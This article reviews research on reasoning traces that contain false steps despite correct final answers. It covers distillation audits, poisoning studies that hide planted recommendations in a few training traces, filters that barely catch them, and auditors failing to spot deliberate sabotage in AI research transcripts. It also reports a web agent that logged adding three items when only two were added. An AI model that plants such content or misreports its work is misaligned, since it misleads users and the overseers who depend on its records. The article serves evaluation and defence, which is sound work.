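The labels from two clinical experts are the best evidence that the judge was not simply reacting to style. The experts independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written a step or how the judge had labelled it. Both found a rise of about 13 percentage points. They gave the same label to 81.6 percent of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.56). Most of the errors they found were medical falsehoods rather than minor wording problems.

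### Where the false steps came from

False steps that passed the answer filter can't be the main cause. The teacher's traces had far fewer flagged steps than the student's did even before training, so if the student had just matched the teacher's error rate, its own would have fallen.

About a quarter of the effect came from answer-hinted traces, which made up only 4.3 percent of the total. After the teacher had repeatedly failed a question, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that, so the answers in these traces were correct by construction. When the researchers trained a new student without them, the rise on the first 500 questions was 11.8 percentage points instead of 16.0.

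To explain the rest, Jiang and colleagues propose that the student learned to write like an expert without acquiring the knowledge to back up each claim. Its improvement in answers fits this explanation. By majority vote, 159 questions went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the untrained student's second choice, so a small shift was enough to change the vote. The trace, however, had to state many facts that are not checked when only the option letter is graded.

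The evidence is against the alternative explanation that the student now settles on an answer first and then generates reasons to fit it. Before it wrote anything, the trained student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, down from 0.75, and it settled on that answer slightly later in the trace.

The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is still incomplete. They trained each student only once, so they could not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

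### Where the effect shrank or reversed

The same audit gave different results for other students and subjects. The medical rows below come from 500-question samples, so the first one differs slightly from the main results.

| Student and test | Right answers before and after, % | Flagged steps before and after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 71.6 → 74.4 | 29.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
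| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

The larger Qwen students still got worse, but by less, as expected if they already knew more medicine. The effect disappeared in school science, where the student already knew most of the answers and the explanations were short and closely tied to them.

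By contrast, Mistral-7B's error rate fell after training. The model was so weak at the start that it seems to have learned some medicine from the teacher's traces as well as their style. The evidence for this drop is weak, however, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9 percent of the model's steps after training and almost none before. If all the uncertain steps were errors, the rate would be about 57 percent both before and after.

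In mathematics, errors rose, but the teacher's traces, with 8.8 percent of steps flagged, were worse than the untrained student's. A teacher can get more answers right without writing better steps.

### Ten altered traces in a thousand

The medical student's errors were accidental and varied from question to question. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could hide one particular false or biased statement in traces with correct answers. They altered the reasoning in 10 organic chemistry traces from a public training set of 1,000 and left every question and final answer unchanged. Then they trained Qwen2.5-14B on the set and asked it 100 questions on a target topic that the training questions did not cover.

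| What the altered traces promoted | Target topic | Answers affected, % |
|---|---|---|
| An invented textbook | Learning materials for chemistry | 79 |
| A particular privacy service | Online privacy | 69 |
| A false account of a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43 |
| A false claim about privacy software | Online privacy | 22 |

The untrained model never gave such answers. For the two chemistry targets, the researchers also tested other topics, and the trained model gave no such answers on those. An outcome check on the training data would have passed all 1,000 traces. The trained model would also have passed a test on ordinary benchmarks, since its score rose from 78.0 to 88.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 39.4 to 51.0 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

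That improvement is measured against the model before any training on the set, so it doesn't show that the altered traces helped. The other 990 traces are the obvious explanation. But developers who download a training set make the same before-and-after comparison, and the improvement would encourage them to keep the altered set.

False concepts were harder to teach than recommendations, probably because they conflicted with what the model had learned earlier. Moderately increasing how long the model could think reduced the rate of false concepts by 12 percentage points, but a larger increase brought them back.

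Later training helped little. The rate for the invented textbook fell from 81 to 80 percent after three more passes over a different, clean set. In a smaller model, training on preferred and rejected mathematical steps lowered the rate from 60 to 51 percent but also cut the MATH-500 score from 63.8 to 51.2 percent.

### What the filters caught

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to find the altered traces before training, using 100 altered and 100 clean ones. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, did not help. A threshold that caught 15 percent of the altered traces also flagged 18 percent of the clean ones, slightly worse than flagging at random.

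The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace's consistency from 1 to 10. One of the two kinds of alteration they used was more noticeable than the other.

| Filter setting | Clean traces flagged, % | Altered traces flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Looser threshold, conspicuous alterations | 14 | 41 |
| Looser threshold, inconspicuous alterations | 14 | 18 |

The judge was barely better than chance on subtle alterations. It did somewhat better when the altered statements concerned a topic unrelated to the question. The clean traces in the test came from other subjects, such as physics and crossword puzzles, so the rates might differ if the altered and clean traces were all about chemistry.

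A judge that checks for inconsistency can be expected to fail this way, because recommending a textbook that does not exist does not contradict a correct chemical derivation. Genuine traces also contain many false starts and abandoned attempts, which can look like tampering.

The false starts were the larger problem in an earlier study, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag logical inconsistencies between question, trace and answer. In one problem set, it flagged 63.8 percent of the altered traces but also 43.9 percent of the clean ones. The check took about 45 seconds per trace, which would be too slow for large training sets.

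### Altered traces that rarely changed the answer

Foerster and colleagues also altered only the reasoning and kept the questions and correct answers. The altered reasoning drifted from the question to a different problem. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on several mixtures and tested it on 400 questions of the kinds they had targeted.

When altered traces made up 5.7 percent of the training set, 10.25 percent of the model's traces ended on the wrong problem, and 3.25 percent of its answers were to the wrong problem. When altered traces made up 17.4 percent, those shares rose to 63.75 percent of traces and 14 percent of answers. So most of the traces that ended on the wrong problem were still followed by an answer to the original question.

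The researchers found only 17 traces out of 680 in which the model's reasoning mentioned the discrepancy and went back and forth about it. More often, the model returned to the original problem as soon as it began its answer. The training had taught it to do this, since every altered example consisted of a derailed trace followed by a correct answer. Training on such pairs teaches a model both to write the bad reasoning and to ignore it when it answers.

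This is a kind of robustness for somebody who needs only the answer, but in a pipeline that stores traces it can produce flawed records with correct answers. An answer filter lets these records through to the next model.

### Training on wrong answers works too

Yu, Liang and colleagues questioned the answer filter by training models on the traces it discards. They had Qwen3-4B make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained four small models separately on each group, with both the standard loss and the alternative.

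Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, models trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of models trained on traces with right answers, and 94.7 percent of their improvement over the untrained models. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1 percent to 42.8 percent when trained on right-answer traces and to 43.2 percent when trained on wrong-answer traces. Results in science, general knowledge and programming were similar.

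The researchers conclude that student models mainly learn how to reason, such as how to break up a problem and keep a long derivation in order, rather than the facts in each trace. In one wrong trace, for example, the model that wrote it had to multiply a long series of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. It recognised the pattern, wrote out the terms and cancelled them properly, but it started one term too late and got 503/2 instead of 502.

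Two further results support the idea. Models trained on wrong answers improved even on the problems those answers were for. Larger models improved almost as much from training on problems they could already solve as from training on a random selection.

That is good evidence that the answer filter adds little accuracy in mathematics, but not that false steps are harmless. The researchers point out that many of the traces with wrong answers were nearly correct, like the one with the fractions, so most of their steps were probably sound. The traces with correct answers may also have had flawed steps. The study used answers both to sort the traces and to score the trained models, so it cannot show whether either group taught the students to write more false statements.

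### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict largely because they scored different things. Both Yu, Liang and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues found that training on flawed traces did little harm to answers on familiar kinds of question. The damage appeared when researchers read the traces or asked about something for which the training set had no correct answers.

That second condition probably explains most of the difference between the 14 percent of answers in the study by Foerster and colleagues and the 79 percent in *Thought-Transfer*. Foerster's model was trained on correct answers to the kinds of problem where its reasoning was supposed to go wrong. Chaudhari's model was trained on correct answers to chemistry problems but none to questions about textbooks, so nothing in the training set contradicted the planted recommendation. The two studies also planted different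 things, and a recommendation may be easier to learn than a detour into another problem.

Repetition probably also matters. In thousands of wrong mathematics traces, the errors differ from one trace to the next, so they don't form a consistent pattern for a student model to learn, whereas ten traces that all promote the same book do. No study here varied repetition separately from the other conditions, so this remains a conjecture.

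Conditions are unfavourable for a purchasing agent trained on its predecessors' traces. The same 8,000-euro figure may appear in hundreds of them, copied from a single note. Few of the orders will be between 8,000 and 10,000 euros, and if the answer key comes from the same memory, it will be wrong for those orders. The model also has no earlier knowledge of the company's rules to check the figure against. Nobody has tested a case like this, but it resembles the invented textbook more than the slip with the fractions.

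### Revising traces before training

One response is to keep the traces with correct answers but edit them first. In the method of Li, Shi and colleagues, the student attempts questions that come with documents. If its answer is right, a second model compares the trace with the documents, removes unsupported statements and spells out missing links. The method then gives the original and edited versions to an unchanged copy of the student and keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable.

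The results below are for Qwen3-8B, trained on one set of questions, MuSiQue, and tested on that set and another, 2Wiki.

| Training | MuSiQue, % correct | 2Wiki, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own traces with right answers, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Revised traces | 58.4 | 68.6 |

The student did worse on MuSiQue when trained on the unedited traces, which had passed the answer filter, than when trained on the bare answers. It did best on both sets when trained on the revised traces, most clearly on the questions it had not trained on. The full method also gives the answer extra weight in the loss, so the gain does not come from editing alone.

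Comparing a trace with documents is a suitable way to check for a false approval limit if the documents include the current purchasing policy. The selection step is weaker, and the 8,000-euro trace would pass it. As the researchers note, recovering the correct answer from a trace does not show that its steps are correct, and the reader can also use the question and the documents.

The method also repairs traces with wrong answers, giving the editing model the correct answer to work towards. In the medical study, traces produced in a similar way caused about a quarter of the rise in false steps. Working from documents may prevent a similar rise, but Li, Shi and colleagues scored only the trained students' answers, not their steps.

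## What human reviewers notice and miss

Suppose a reviewer opens the record of the 12,400-euro order. The order went to a manager, as it should have, and the reasoning is short and clear. The reviewer would have to look up the limit in the purchasing policy to find the error, but a correct decision gives little reason to do that. Łajewska and Balog (2026) report something similar in *Trust Me on This*, a study of AI answers with explanations. Some participants dismissed or overlooked the explanations when they felt confident that they understood the topic.

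### A right verdict with a flawed explanation

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice flawed reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture of a social situation, with a short description and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations had no inserted errors. In the others, the researchers had left out a necessary step, contradicted an earlier step or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

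Participants flagged 39.4 percent of the omissions, 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the inventions, along with 15.5 percent of the clean explanations. Half of the items had a verdict that matched the label in the source dataset, and half had the opposite verdict. An appendix gives the results separately:

| Explanation | Flagged when the verdict was correct, % | Flagged when the verdict was wrong, % |
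|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |
| Invention | 51 | 78 |

The middle column corresponds to answer-preserving corruption. When the verdict was correct, readers missed nearly half of the contradictions and inventions, and more than two-thirds of the omissions.

A wrong verdict raised the flag rate for clean explanations by 23 percentage points, about as much as for flawed ones. It therefore did not clearly make readers better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, and they seem to have become readier to report errors of any kind. This makes a flag more informative when the answer is right. If one explanation in ten contained a contradiction, about 60 percent of flags would be justified when the verdicts were correct, but only 25 percent when they were wrong. These figures are rough because each cell of the table represents only about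 100 people.

Agreement and trust were correlated (0.82), and both were lower among people who reported an error (−0.29 for agreement, −0.45 for trust). Readers who missed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for clean explanations. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99.

The correlations don't show that agreement made people careless, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it did. Participants rated their agreement after looking for errors, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. The comparison between verdicts is better evidence, because the researchers chose which verdict each person saw.

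Omissions are hard to notice because there is no sentence to object to. Readers may also supply the missing step themselves and assume, sometimes correctly, that it was too obvious to write down. Omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' untampered explanations. In the purchasing record, the missing detail might be which subsidiary's policy the limit came from.

Moral questions have no agreed answers, so "correct" here means only that a verdict matched the dataset. The participants were crowd workers, and a purchasing specialist might do better with a purchasing record. Because readers answered a single yes-or-no question, a flaw counted as detected even if the reader objected to a different sentence. The question also prompted readers to look for an error, and a manager skimming a log gets no such prompt.

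### Tone, length and fluency

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Readers flagged 50.4 percent of the hedged versions (with words such as "might"), 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones (with words such as "definitely"). Agreement and trust hardly changed. The flagging rates appear to include the clean explanations, since the rate for the flawed ones alone was about 58 percent. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore reflect fewer false alarms.

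Longer reasoning does not seem to be more persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew something relevant that the AI did not. They agreed with the AI in 77.3 percent of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 percent when they saw extensive reasoning. Length is more likely to do harm by tiring readers than by persuading them. Experienced users surveyed by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long and repetitive, and said they could not follow conclusions back to their premises.

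Fluent reasoning can make an answer more convincing to people who cannot check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants judged each answer. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

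| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| The model's full trace | 76 | 55 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But in their data, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. The one-sided argument did somewhat more harm. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

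Palod and colleagues did not ask whether the steps were true, so a reader who correctly accepted an answer may also have accepted a false premise.

### Guessing which step mattered

A reviewer may also want to know which statements the model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell by reading. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for grade-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence.

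Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. The best participant scored 48 percent. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time. Participants did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 percent) than on those from Qwen (20.9 percent).

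One question shows why the task is so hard. A trace about a runner contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gives this distance made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

A reader who chose the sentence that gives the distance would have found the logical support for the statement, but not what caused the model to write it. The study is therefore good evidence that reading a trace cannot replace a dependence test. It is much weaker evidence on whether people can spot a false approval limit.

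### Experts and long logs

Specialists miss many errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which journal reviewers read manuscripts with inserted errors. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight errors. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training packages brought only modest improvements.

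Agent logs are longer and less orderly than manuscripts. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors AI tools and 90 minutes per transcript. The auditors' ratings separated deliberately corrupted projects from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

Few reviewers spend that long in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb, and a small study in which software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

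Reviewers who read only the agent's final report save time but can miss the fault. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analyses. Experts examined 32 runs in which the agent had taken a wrong route through the analysis. Seventeen of the reports contained conclusions or recommendations that the analysis ruled out. The other 15 left out the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so someone reading only those reports might have found nothing wrong.

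*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, in which people reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. One participant read the log and believed it.

In the second, people used different summaries of the log to judge whether answers were correct. They found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and the purchasing record would look fine by that standard.

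The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display than when they used the old one (0.85). The study had too few participants to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence suggests that users' confidence is a poor measure of how well such a display works.

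### What review tools change

ReasonDiag, a tool that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues presented in March 2026, looks for suspect steps before a person reads the trace. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The reviewer sees the whole trace as a row of steps, with suspected errors in red and arcs leading to the later steps that build on them. Clicking a suspect step shows the evidence for and against it, or the premises that fail to support it. The original text is available beside the diagrams.

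In one trace, a user tracked a baseball statistic through the model's reasoning. The model first recalled the figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then repeated it as fact in later steps without finding new evidence. A reader who looked only at the later steps would not have known that the model had been unsure.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. However, Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report participants' accuracy or speed, so there is no evidence yet that the tool improves either. The automatic detector found 80 percent of the faulty sentences in a separate set of 13 traces, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct, so users have to dismiss more than two false flags for each real one.

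Two controlled experiments measured how presentation affects error-finding, with apparently opposite results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to maths problems either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays. All three displays showed the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour. Students identified the faulty step 66.1 percent of the time with plain text and 85.2 percent of the time with the best display, a graph of the steps. They were also slightly faster with the graph, but the difference was not statistically significant.

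Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent on the right-or-wrong judgement, higher than the average for any display. The results for locating the faulty step are more convincing, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants and found that plain step-by-step text worked best. Some of the others set out a plan first or divided the problem into smaller ones. With plain steps, participants located 95.5 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of clean traces. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, they located 57.1 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of clean traces.

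Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write new reasoning for each format. So adding a reference panel to a trace may help even if rewriting the trace as a plan does not. The figures from Lim and colleagues' error-finding task are imprecise because each participant judged each format only once. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so an error-free version could have revealed the error in another.

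The solutions in both studies were only a few steps long, and the readers could check most of the mathematics without outside documents, so neither study establishes what would work for long agent logs.

### Which review instructions have evidence behind them

Reviewers could judge the steps before they see the answer, so that a correct answer can't reassure them, but none of these experiments tested this. The closest support comes from research on cognitive forcing, or making people stop and think before they accept AI advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. According to the summary of that research in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), the method may reduce overreliance but requires effort.

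Hiding the decision would not be enough for the purchasing record, because anyone who reads that the limit is 8,000 euros and the order is for 12,400 can work out the decision. The reviewer would have to see the limit on its own and look for it in the policy. Judging steps separately is at least workable for specialists, since the two clinical experts who labelled medical steps agreed about four times in five.

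Asking for arguments on both sides is supported by slightly more direct evidence. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, only this form of explanation clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation, though only by about 6 points. However, those arguments were about the answer. For an error that leaves the answer correct, the reviewer would need arguments for and against the premise that the limit is 8,000 euros.

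Naming the kinds of flaw to look for, especially missing steps, might also help reviewers. Park and colleagues found that it helped LLM judges find omissions, but they did not test it on people. They also suggest a closer audit whenever a reader disagrees with the model's verdict. That would miss the 12,400-euro order, as would checking only split votes in a debate.

Reviewers therefore also have to examine some records that nobody has questioned. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have used an unintended shortcut. The purchasing run would not stand out this way, so a reviewer would be more likely to find it in a random sample of successful runs.

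## Checking the reasoning step by step

Even a small random sample of successful runs can contain thousands of steps, more than a reviewer can look up one by one. In a step-level audit, a model usually does most of that work. For the 12,400-euro order, the audit could go like this:

1. The system cuts the record into three steps: the limit is 8,000 euros, 12,400 is above 8,000, and the order needs approval.
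2. It gives the steps to an LLM judge, along with the purchasing policy.
3. The judge labels the first step false, because the policy sets the limit at 10,000 euros, and labels the other two valid.
4. The system combines the labels into a verdict on the whole record and keeps it out of the memory store.

Without the policy, all three labels would probably have been favourable. Poor choices at the other stages can hide an error too.

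### Where one step ends

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected maths solutions from twelve models for *ProcessBench*. Some models started a new paragraph after almost every line, while others put several arguments in one. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had another model insert new ones after each complete step. That model altered the content of fewer than 0.5 percent of the solutions, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer changed.

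This safeguard is itself an outcome check. If the model changed a premise but not the answer, the altered solution would stay in the set. An auditor can catch such changes by confirming that the text is identical to the original apart from the breaks.

If a step is too long, a single label covers several claims, and a false figure can go unnoticed among true statements. Splitting the reasoning into steps that are too short can separate a claim from its conditions. For example, "The limit is 12,000 euros" may be false on its own but true when followed by "including tax".

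Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *TRUST* that the way a reasoning trace is divided greatly affects how well auditors find its errors. Their method divides the trace into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and records which parts depend on which. With the trace divided this way, a panel of human and automated auditors reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors flagged. The score fell to 0.40 when the trace was divided at random or after a fixed number of sentences. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test used only ten grade-school problems and all three cruder methods scored exactly 0.40.

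### What the judge sees

In the audit of medical reasoning, the judge saw each step alone. More context helps with some errors and makes others easier to miss:

| The judge gets | It can catch | It tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One step alone | False facts that it knows about | Invalid inferences, contradictions between steps |
| The step and all earlier ones | Invalid inferences, contradictions with earlier steps | False premises that earlier steps repeat, later retractions |
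| The whole record | Contradictions anywhere, retractions | Flaws that a correct conclusion makes look harmless |
| The whole record and the correct answer | Steps that lead to a wrong answer | False premises that lead to the correct answer |

A judge that can't see the answer key has to solve the problem itself, and it will probably miss mistakes it would have made too. The specialists who labelled the solutions for Zheng and colleagues all had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but even they became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The researchers therefore gave them reference answers and worked solutions, and told them to check every step anyway.

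A worked solution is much more useful here than a bare answer because it includes intermediate values to compare. A key that contains only "needs approval" matches the purchasing record's answer but can't be used to check the limit. Showing a judge the key can also cause false alarms. The judge may reject a valid route because the key uses a different one or, as in the medical audit, mark a diagnosis that is only being considered as an error. An auditor with enough resources could label the steps first without the key and then with it, and look closely at the steps whose labels change.

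### Labels for steps and a score for the record

Once a record contains an error, it becomes debatable how to label the steps after it. If a solution calculates *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the later algebra may be valid and still give wrong values. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the first error. That is enough to reject a maths solution, but a stored note may contain several false premises, and another agent could rely on any of them. *MPBench* (2025), a test that includes images, scores finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks.

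Premises and inferences also need separate labels. In "12,400 is above the 8,000-euro limit", the limit is wrong but the comparison is valid, so a single label can't record both.

An auditor must also choose how to combine the step labels into one score. Suppose a judge scores 20 steps from 0 to 1, giving the one false step 0.1 and the rest 0.95. The mean is 0.91, which hides the false step. The minimum is 0.1. The product is 0.04, but a clean record with 20 scores of 0.95 has a product of only 0.36, so multiplying penalises long records. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some models and the minimum for others, following the earlier papers that introduced them. The minimum is the natural choice for a memory store, because one false premise is enough to mislead a later agent.

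False alarms are also more likely in long records. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a 30-step record with no flawed steps has a 45 percent chance of getting at least one false flag.

### How process reward models get their labels

A general LLM judge works from instructions. A process reward model learns from labelled steps to give each new step a score. In the usual version, the score depends on the question and the text so far:

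score of step *t* = *R*(question, steps 1 to *t*), between 0 and 1

Training lowers this loss, where *y* is the label of a step and *r* is the model's score for it:

loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)], added up over all steps

The model can therefore learn to distinguish good steps from bad ones only as well as the labels allow. People can supply them, as they did for PRM800K, a large set of labelled maths solutions, but this is slow and expensive. Developers often use continuations instead. They cut a solution off after step *t*, have a model finish it *K* times, and compare the resulting answers with the key. There are two common rules:

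- The soft rule uses the share of the *K* continuations that reach the right answer as the label.
- The hard rule gives the step a 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and a 0 otherwise.

Both rules turn an outcome check into a step label, and they inherit its weakness. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it 60 percent of the time. With eight continuations, the probability that at least one succeeds is

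1 − 0.4^8 = 0.9993

so the hard rule labels the wrong step correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. The soft rule gives it a label of about 0.6. If a label of 0.5 or more counts as correct, the step still passes 83 percent of the time.

The hard rule is more likely to pass a wrong step when more continuations are sampled. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the step passes 57 percent of the time with eight continuations and 81 percent with sixteen.

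Correct steps can also be mislabeled as wrong. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds from a correct step only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43 percent of the time, and the step gets a 0. A wrong step with the same success rate gets the same labels on average, so these rules cannot distinguish the two.

In the purchasing record, a continuation can reach the correct answer without correcting the false limit. Every continuation that correctly compares 12,400 with 8,000 sends the order for approval, so both rules give the false limit a perfect label.

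### Removing the recoveries

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from the hard rule with human labels on PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The researchers proposed a two-stage repair in January 2026.

In the first stage, an LLM judge reads each continuation that reached the right answer. If a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being checked, that continuation no longer counts as a success. The system then applies the hard rule to what is left. With a small 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to 67–69 percent.

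The second stage deals with the remaining errors during training. The researchers train a process reward model on the corrected labels and have it score the same steps again. They replace a label with the model's score when the two differ by more than a set amount. They then retrain the model and repeat the process.

The first stage depends on the model writing out its corrections, so it would often find nothing in the output of the reasoning models that recovered silently in more than half of cases. The second stage assumes that a strong disagreement more often means a bad label than a mistake by the model. That may not hold when almost a third of the labels still differ from human ones, and a mistake that the model has already learned from the labels will produce no disagreement. Neither stage would correct the label of the 8,000-euro limit.

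The trained models did improve considerably, however, when Xie and colleagues tested them on ProcessBench.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 maths solutions, and the task is to identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues drew the problems from four public sets, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level, and chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, which removed about 30 percent.

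The labels give a direct measure of how often flawed reasoning ends in a right answer:

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step, % |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8 |

On the hardest set, slightly more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a flaw. The definition of a flaw was broad and included missing conditions and justifications as well as false statements. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, so the rates for current models may differ. But the share of right answers with flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions for the set.

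For scoring, let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which a model names the correct first error, and *c* the share of clean solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

This differs from the usual F1. A model that approves everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, however many clean solutions there are. A model also gets no credit if it detects an error but names the wrong step, so *a* understates how often it flags flawed records.

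The following results come from Xie and colleagues. The middle columns cover Omni-MATH and the last column averages F1 over all four sets.

| Model | First error found, % | Clean solutions flagged, % | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hard-rule labels | 12.9 | 45.4 | 30.4 |
| After removing announced recoveries | 20.8 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| After the second stage too | 32.9 | 38.1 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o, given instructions only | 45.2 | 34.4 | 61.9 |
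| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.2 | 17.0 | 73.5 |

The repair nearly doubled the average score, but on the hardest problems the repaired model flagged errors in error-free solutions more often than it found the error in flawed ones. The last model in the table was trained on almost twelve times as many samples, which its developers had also filtered.

ProcessBench is less informative about answer-preserving corruption than its scores suggest. Of its 2,221 flawed solutions, 521 have a right final answer. The other 1,700 have a wrong one, so an outcome check would also catch them. Since *a* pools the two groups, a model could score well mainly on the solutions with wrong answers. A separate score for the 521 would be more useful to anyone who stores or trains on records that have passed an answer check.

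### PRMBench

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of fault, such as a missing condition, a contradiction or a false statement made with great confidence. One further category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test for false alarms. The full set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and accepted more than 92 percent of the alterations as correct.

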